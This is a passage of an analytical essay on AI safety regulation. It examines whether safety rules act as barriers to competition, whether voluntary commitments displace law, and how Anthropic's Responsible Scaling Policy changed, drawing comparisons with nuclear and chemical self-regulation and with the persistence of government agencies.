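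Kahn answers Sacks with the example of San Francisco's restaurants, which face more rules than OpenAI does at the federal level. Big chains can follow those rules more easily, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that fixed costs don't always destroy competition, but opening a restaurant is cheap. In AI, a few companies already dominate because of the cost of computing power. Safety rules would affect the number of competitors much less than that cost does, though losing even one would matter in a market with so few.

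### Which companies the thresholds reach

Several of the main laws and bills exempt small companies, which weakens the argument that safety rules are barriers to competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

| Law or bill | Companies with the heaviest duties |
| --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
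| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| European Union, AI Act | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |

The company with $100 million in revenue, for which compliance would cost 10% of revenue, avoids the heaviest duties in all three American cases. If anything, California's law gives a well-funded newcomer a small advantage. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and a model as powerful as OpenAI's must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million.

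The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would sort AI companies into several tiers. According to the newsletter amuse on X, which is critical of the bill, only companies in the top tier would need a licensed outside body to keep assessing them. That tier would almost certainly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and few others. Large developers below it would face annual audits. The newsletter acknowledges that "a garage lab" wouldn't face a federal licensing board on its first day, but warns that a growing company could reach the threshold and find only a handful of approved assessors, all of them busy.

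In the United States, the best remaining version of the argument seems to be about a growing, medium-sized challenger, such as a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million and which now owes the full $10 million. But that is 2% of its revenue, and the share would fall to 0.7% if revenue tripled the following year. Frontier companies have grown faster than that. Anthropic's revenue rate in August was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025.

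Europe's threshold is a bigger problem because it ignores revenue and is ten times lower. On the same assumptions about rent and speed, a model trained on 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million in computing, so a $10 million compliance bill would add roughly 70%. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold, including work by the French company Mistral, which is far smaller than OpenAI or Google. The EU's code of practice makes some allowance for smaller companies, and the true cost of compliance may be well below $10 million. Still, if safety rules exclude challengers, they're more likely to do so in Europe than in California.

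Even the European compute threshold did not cover the Chinese challenger DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Products built on V3 alarmed investors in American AI companies in January 2025. Compute thresholds also come to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Partly for this reason, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating frontier companies instead of individual models.

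### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have a different problem, which a revenue threshold can't solve. They publish the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run or alter it. Ball points out that such a developer usually can't monitor how people use the model and can't stop them from removing its safeguards. A rule requiring developers to do either would cost Anthropic some money, but an open-weight developer might be unable to comply however much it spent.

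The Townhall column that Claude mostly wrote names Meta's open models as the competitor most exposed to federal regulation. It also says that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year. Meta could therefore pay for any audit, which doesn't fit well with the column's claim that only a large company can absorb the burden of audits. If regulation did threaten Meta's open models, the threat would come from what the rules required of them, and critics would need to identify the specific requirement.

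The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, both companies would gain from a rule that open models couldn't meet. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks. Whether that's possible depends on the risk. An open developer can publish test results before release as easily as a closed one, but would find it harder to cut off a user who is trying to make a weapon. If that danger is serious enough, a rule that excludes open models could be justified on safety grounds and still greatly benefit Anthropic.

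### Who has lobbied for the rules

The third step, that large companies are asking for the rules, is true of some companies and some rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI's lobbyists have backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance said he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking to be regulated.

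But large companies have also fought safety rules, though the argument predicts that they would support them. The biggest fight so far was over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Critics who say that safety rules protect big AI companies, including Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm, also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

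The pattern has continued. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). It raised more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

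Meta and Google did not want the rules, even though they could most easily pay to comply, which suggests that the rules would not mainly benefit large companies. They apparently expected to lose more from the rules than they would gain from having fewer rivals. That makes sense if the cost of computing already keeps most rivals out. It also fits a wider weakness in Stigler's theory, which is that industries have opposed too many new regulations for anyone to believe that they generally acquire them (ProMarket, 2021).

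Keeping out rivals is only one possible motive for Anthropic's and OpenAI's support. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, so a company might support it to avoid following many different sets of rules. Companies may also want a government stamp to reassure customers, as the packers did, or they may believe what they say about the danger. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks proposed a way to test that belief. He told Amodei and Altman that they are the frontier and should slow down if they're worried, without asking for regulation first. Slowing down would show that a company took the risk seriously, but a company that refused might still be sincere, since it could reasonably fear that a less careful rival would overtake it.

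Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson takes three reasons for this from Metcalf: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect companies to influence the rules, but they don't show whether companies will push for stricter or weaker ones. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to get a strict rule, or just as easily hide one to avoid any rule. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak regulation.

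### Telling a barrier from a cost

Concern for safety could not explain some of the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules. A new airline had to prove that the public needed it, and its competitors had a say in the decision. An AI law would deserve the same suspicion if it limited the number of licences, let established developers object to a newcomer's application, or required a technique that only they used. The newsletter Amuse on X suggests asking whether each provision of the bill measures a danger or rewards familiarity with one laboratory's methods. The question is also useful for people who view the bill more favourably.

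When a rule serves a real safety purpose but costs money, a cheaper version might protect the public equally well. Congress could pay for testing out of taxes, as it did with meat inspection, or charge developers in proportion to revenue. The Townhall column argues for legal liability over audits because liability grows with the harm a product does. Liability would spare small companies the fixed cost of an audit, but a startup with $20 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than it gives Google.

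A bill's history also provides evidence of whether a company is using it to exclude smaller rivals, since such a company should be trying to lower the thresholds, remove exemptions or add requirements that it already meets. If OpenAI's lobbyists were asking Congress to extend the FRONTIER Act's top tier to companies with $500 million in revenue, the accusation would be much stronger. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said publicly in September 2026 that a federal law should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. OpenAI's lobbyists may say something different in private.

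Once a law is in force, researchers could measure its effect on competition by counting how many new companies cross the threshold each year and how many stop just short of it, and by comparing how long new and established developers wait for an assessment. Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If a new developer then waited nine months for an auditor while OpenAI waited six weeks, the law would be acting as a barrier, whatever its sponsors had intended. It would be capture only if OpenAI, or another company that gained from the delay, had worked to cause it.

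## Voluntary commitments that take the place of law

The opposite charge is that voluntary safety work protects AI companies from new laws. A company that tests its own models and publishes a safety framework can tell legislators that the problem is under control, and the legislators may then weaken, postpone or drop a bill. If companies intend this result and it harms the public, it is corrosive capture.

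### The substitution argument

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, call the tactic "regulatory backburning", after fighting a wildfire with a smaller, controlled fire. They describe the case for voluntary testing as a loop. Developers present their tests as rigorous, so it seems safe to rely on a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. Developers also present the science of testing as new, so it seems too early to put tests into law. A new science needs more research, and that research, some of which the companies fund, makes the tests look even more rigorous.

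Companies have argued this way. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Amodei gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in his 2024 comments on California's SB 1047. But a test can be good enough to justify a precaution and still be too crude to write into law. Yew and Judge accept that the safety methods may work. They show that companies have made the argument, which is much easier than showing that a legislature acted on it.

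AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal government in August 2024, while much of the industry was fighting SB 1047. The contrast between accepting voluntary testing and opposing legislation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had just said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

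Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies may also be replacing older safety standards. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Society is supposed to decide what "acceptably" means, often as a number. For example, a protective device in the highest standard grade may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers have borrowed the term, but they choose their own thresholds and usually express them in words such as "catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". Their paper is about military AI and doesn't try to show that this practice delayed any law. A developer could reply that nobody knows how to calculate such a failure rate for a general-purpose model, but that would also be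 a good reason not to use the model in a weapon.

Birhane and colleagues put more of the blame on governments. They cite Britain's delay of its AI bill and German authorities' discussions about withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. A government that wants investment may do these things without any safety promise from the industry, so they are weak evidence that voluntary commitments are taking the place of law.

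Substitution doesn't always harm the public. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In a simple version, a law would be worth B to the public, and campaigning for it would cost K in time and money. An industry can prevent the campaign by volunteering measures worth V, as long as

V ≥ B − K

If a law is worth $100 million to the public and campaigning for it costs $30 million, voluntary measures worth $70 million leave the public no worse off than if it had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid the stricter law.

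This assumes that the public can judge what the measures are worth. If they are worth $20 million but appear to be worth $70 million, the campaign still stops and the public loses $50 million. The harm therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can check what companies have promised and done.

### When an industry can police itself

Suppose that one of ten companies can save $50 million by skimping on safety, which raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company $3 billion, so the expected cost of skimping is only $30 million, and it skimps. If the accident would also cost each of its nine rivals $2 billion, through new regulation or lost public confidence, their combined expected loss is

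9 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $180 million

The rivals have a strong reason to stop the company from skimping, and a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. But they need to be able to detect the skimping and impose the penalty.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association set up Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The association sent no outside inspectors and in practice didn't punish members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. Members improved no faster than the others, and there were signs that they improved more slowly.

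Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members' plants had considerably fewer accidents than comparable plants, although the same researchers found that members polluted more. Shared exposure might explain the difference, because an explosion at one plant frightens the public about all of them, while a plant's routine emissions hardly affect its rivals.

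Nuclear operators had a stronger reason to watch one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident happened at one company's plant, but it damaged public confidence in every operator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules for the whole industry. Within a year of the accident, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) is a study of what followed the accident.

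INPO regularly sends teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learned how their plants compared at an annual meeting. The operators' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums. The NRC's backing also mattered, as at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

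Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was getting stricter at the same time and every utility belonged to INPO, which left none for comparison. Inspectors from both bodies also missed serious problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid over several years.

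| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to rivals from one company's accident | Large for explosions, small for routine pollution | Large | Probably large, but rivals may also gain customers |
| Inspection | By the company itself | By INPO staff and other utilities | By the company and evaluators it invites |
| Cost of a bad result | Little | Higher premiums, embarrassment among peers, attention from the NRC | Mostly bad publicity |
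| Regulator in reserve | Environmental agencies, with no role in enforcing the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | The EU AI Office, and states that enforce mainly publication and reporting |

AI companies are closer to the chemical industry on most of these points. Competition between them would also make INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities had a local monopoly, so a utility could let another's engineers inspect it without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly and worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but testing a rival's model reveals much less than spending two weeks inside a nuclear plant.

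### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

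Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

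The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies work out at 17%.)

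These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its models well but doesn't say so gets zero, even though most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. Some of the high scores don't mean much either. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. All 16 companies met the commitment to report what their models can do, but such reports also help them promote their models.

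The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since some companies would have tested their models anyway. It does show that, well over a year after most of the companies signed, the public still couldn't tell whether they had done much of what they promised. That means nobody outside the companies knew the value of V in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model.

In a newer study, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure what companies promise on paper, not whether they keep those promises.

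### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and by July 2026 was on its ninth version. The main changes, most of them recorded in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, were these:

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set safety levels, with safeguards to match each |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, and widened an exception for cases where rivals were less careful |
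| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the unilateral commitment to pause, and added regular risk reports and a list of public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Stated that Anthropic might still choose to pause, gave its oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and revised the threshold for automated research twice |

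Anthropic's original policy sorted models into levels by risk. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that posed a greater risk, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

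Anthropic had also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that level 4 was still not fully defined. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one specified which abilities would require level 4. The policy still lacked the promised "warning sign evaluations", which would have shown that a model was close to those abilities.

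The release didn't break the promise, because Anthropic had withdrawn it seven weeks earlier, arguing that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. But on its policy updates page, Anthropic described the March changes as minor and mentioned the new commitment without the one it replaced. Readers had to open a separate document to find out which commitment had been removed.

The February 2026 change was much bigger, and Anthropic explained it at length. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

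Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished. Some safeguards that higher levels might require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could achieve alone.

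*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, mentions another of the company's arguments, that a rule forcing a costly pause at a certain threshold also gives the company a reason to decide that its model hasn't reached the threshold. This seems the best of the arguments, because the tests are ambiguous and Anthropic interprets them itself.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He also reported that many expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. If Anthropic couldn't keep such a commitment, other companies had less reason to make one.

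Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, also disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. They noted that a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, so the commitment had never been unconditional. They preferred an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it won't keep. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the old commitment was firm, and worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

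The public goals that Anthropic added aren't binding, but they have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one of them, an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, although its policy no longer included a general promise to pause. A company can be careful without a binding promise, but outsiders then have to rely on its executives to keep choosing caution.

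The collective action argument supports much of the critics' case. If no company can hold back alone without losing too much ground to its rivals, voluntary promises will fail when they become hard to keep, which is when they matter most. Anthropic accepts a good deal of this. Its policy now recommends that third parties judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate, possibly with the backing of national regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should be campaigning harder for such rules.

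### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also said that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

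OpenAI's clause makes the stricter safeguards the default, and the company has to justify relaxing them. Anthropic's 2024 exception worked similarly, but since February 2026 Anthropic has started from a lower level of safeguards. It will delay a very capable model until it can make a strong safety argument if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that all the relevant ones can make such an argument themselves. Companies know little about one another's private safeguards, so such evidence will be hard to get. Uncertainty about competitors therefore tends to keep OpenAI's stricter rules in force and to prevent Anthropic's from taking effect.

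Conditional promises can also weaken one another. If xAI released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, and a third company could then cite OpenAI's change to justify doing the same. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but this does little to limit how much it can relax its safeguards if the other developer's are very poor.

Anthropic's framework has survived the loss of its best-known promise, and 11 other companies have adopted something similar. A framework is useful to a company whatever it promises, because it sets out which tests staff should run and gives customers and officials something to read. Abandoning it would cause a scandal, but few people notice when a clause changes. The other companies mostly copied the structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards and chose their own terms, so the number of published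 frameworks is a poor guide to what the companies have agreed to do. Some of Anthropic's revisions, such as the regular risk reports, gave outsiders more to check than the 2023 version did.

### Weaker and later rules in Europe

Europe has a binding law, the AI Act, but companies have influenced its details and timetable. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission had the code drafted with industry participation, and Birhane and colleagues say that each stage weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Even so, the code is closer to INPO than to the White House commitments, because a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, still has to obey the law.

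The delay affected a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit decisions. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but proposed a delay that November. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the resulting amendment moved these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

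The industry asked for a delay and got one, but that doesn't prove capture. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which was true. Companies have a large part in writing those standards, so an industry could in principle postpone a law by working slowly on its standards. Showing that this happened would require evidence of who held up the work and why. The same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

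The companies that asked for the pause complained about cost and complexity. They didn't offer voluntary safety work in place of the law, so the idea that voluntary commitments replace law explains little of this.

### From voluntary framework to statute

The strongest evidence against the substitution argument comes from California and New York, which now require large developers to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic introduced voluntarily. Anthropic says that encouraging such laws was part of its plan, and Williams and Freund agree that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws. Legislators could see that the requirement was practical because several companies were already meeting it.

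California's SB 53 also makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to define level 4, but it would have had to say so publicly.

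The fine is small for Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can avoid fines by setting easier targets. Anthropic now meets its legal duties mainly through a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", rather than through the document that inspired the law. It had a sensible reason to separate the two, since it wanted to keep some ambitious goals.

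The frameworks may also have lowered legislators' ambitions. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits, while SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. But Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were put to risky uses, and could give the public a false sense of security. Companies' self-regulation was not his reason for the veto.

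In 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept federal or European arrangements in place of state requirements. This came closest to an outright request that a voluntary commitment replace law, because one of the federal arrangements it meant was a voluntary testing agreement it had already signed. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month, and OpenAI still had to publish a framework under state law.

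## Institutions that outlive their purpose

Anthropic's safety framework has outlasted the promise that made it well known. Most American government agencies created since the Second World War have closed, although many people believe that such agencies outlive their purpose and last forever. Some institutions do outlive their purpose, but distinguishing them from those that are still useful requires a careful definition.

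### What makes an institution self-sustaining

A self-sustaining institution is a body, rule or programme that meets three conditions:

- It had a stated purpose.
- Someone has fulfilled that purpose, or it has lapsed, either because nobody needs it any more or because the institution has stopped serving it.
- The institution survives through effects that it produces itself, such as jobs, budgets, clients and habits.

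Let K be what an institution costs each year, P the yearly value of its original purpose, S the political weight of the people who have come to depend on it, and D the trouble of closing it, all expressed in money. Whoever has the power to close it will probably leave it alone as long as

P + S + D > K

Suppose an office costs $50 million a year. If its work is still worth $70 million, it survives because the need continues, no matter how hard its staff also lobby for it. If the work is now worth nothing, but closing the office would cause politicians $60 million worth of trouble from staff, contractors and clients, the office is self-sustaining. An office that costs only $1 million may survive through inertia, with no supporters at all, because abolishing it would take more of the legislature's time than the saving is worth.

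P includes the value of insurance, so a fire station still has a purpose in a year without fires. A body that tests AI models for rare catastrophes will seem unnecessary in most years, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its P is large or zero.

### How institutions keep themselves going

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which an organisation's procedures become ends in themselves. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The Labor Department ruled that Balchen couldn't become an American citizen because his time on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the required five years of residence. Similarly, METR's conflict-of-interest checklist produced a correct "No" about an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

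Organisations can also deliberately replace their goals. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. By the 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. It funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which went into use in April 1955, and polio cases in the United States soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful. According to the March of Dimes' own history, its president, Basil O'Connor, began planning what it would do next about two years before the vaccine was licensed. In July 1958, after studying opinion polls, the charity announced a new mission of preventing birth defects.

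The sociologist David Sills had studied the charity's volunteers for a book published the year before, and thought it likely to find a new goal, a process he called the succession of goals. The March of Dimes meets all three conditions, since it had largely achieved its purpose and its network of chapters and donors made a new one possible. It went on to do useful work, including a campaign to persuade women to take folic acid, which prevents some birth defects. But its later goals were harder to achieve. In 2003 it set out to cut premature births by at least 15% by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the charity extended the campaign to 2020.

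The economist Brian Arthur studied increasing returns, in which each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. Suppose nine AI developers all report results on an old test. Each developer values the old test at 1 and a better one at 3, and gains another 0.5 for every rival it can compare itself with. Staying with the old test is worth

1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5

Anyone who switches alone gets only 3, so nobody switches, although all nine would get 7 if they switched together. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to getting stuck this way, because competitors can't easily displace a bad law and the politicians who would bear the burden of changing it may have left office before the benefits arrive.

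Avner Greif and David Laitin (2004) asked how an institution changes the conditions it depends on. Medieval Genoa hired an outsider, the podestà, to keep the peace between its rival clans. This worked for over a century, but the clans kept building their strength in case it failed, which made the peace harder to keep. Venice shared out its offices in a way that gradually weakened the clans, so its system became easier to maintain. Greif and Laitin called arrangements like Venice's self-reinforcing and those like Genoa's self-undermining. In the inequality, a self-reinforcing institution is one that raises its own S or D over time.

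Checking can become a ritual too. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that were easy to audit. When a scandal showed that the auditors had missed something, people usually demanded more auditing. An institution that grows after both success and failure is very hard to get rid of. Some of that growth may be justified, though, since a missed problem can be a good reason to pay for better audits.

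### How often government bodies end

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) contributed a lot to the belief that agencies never die. Kaufman listed 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different result by tracking every agency that began between 1946 and 1997 and was listed in the government's official manual, except advisory bodies and a few other types. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%.

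Kaufman's method favoured survivors, because an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945 appears on neither the 1923 list nor the 1973 one. Kaufman also studied only executive departments, which may be unusually durable, and many of the organisations on the 1923 list carried out basic functions of the state. Kaufman admitted that the selection leaned heavily towards continuity.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal New Deal bodies created during Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. About 54% lasted no more than 12 years, so Kaufman's two snapshots would have missed all of these. Only 16 still existed in 2007.

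These figures depend on the definition of an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff stayed on, but not if only its name had changed. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. As Lewis points out, the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the authority to carry it out. The 59% is therefore a good estimate of how often agencies end, but it overstates how often their work ends.

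It can be unclear when an institution ended. The Federal Helium Reserve dated from the 1920s and was meant to supply airships. Congress ordered the sale of the helium in 1996, and the government completed the sale of the reserve in 2024, but Boin and colleagues write that Congress eliminated the reserve in 1995. By 2024 the main customers included hospitals, which use helium to cool MRI scanners, so the reserve had a real purpose again, though a different one.

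Politics explains many agency closures. In Lewis's estimates, an agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created. Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The New Deal bodies fit this pattern less well. Democrats had created them, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended, often because the emergency had passed.

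An agency's age also affects its risk of closure. Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk rises at first and peaks about five years after an agency begins. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi had argued that the risk should be highest at the start and then fall, because an agency steadily gathers supporters. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians wait before deciding whether to close an agency because closure is expensive and hard to reverse, and they learn about the agency's quality only from occasional failures. Agencies were also less likely to close when the government had a large deficit, which fits the idea that closure costs money before it saves any.

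Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* and found the highest average death rates in the American federal government. This does not prove that public bodies close more readily than private ones, because Glor excluded the two groups of businesses with the highest rates, and several of the remaining studies covered newspapers, telephone companies or very large firms.

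### Zombie organisations

International organisations can survive while doing very little. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental bodies created since 1815 have ended, but such a count treats an organisation that achieves nothing as a survivor.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure whether such organisations were still working. The study covered 70 organisations that had promoted free trade among their members at some time between 1948 and 2013. It classed an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. If the organisation was active, Gray compared trade among its members with what a "gravity model" predicted:

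ln T = a + b₁ ln Y₁ + b₂ ln Y₂ + b₃ ln D + other terms

Here T is trade between two countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are the sizes of their economies, and D is the distance between their capitals. The other terms cover a shared language, border or colonial history. Gray classed an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a zombie if they traded less. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

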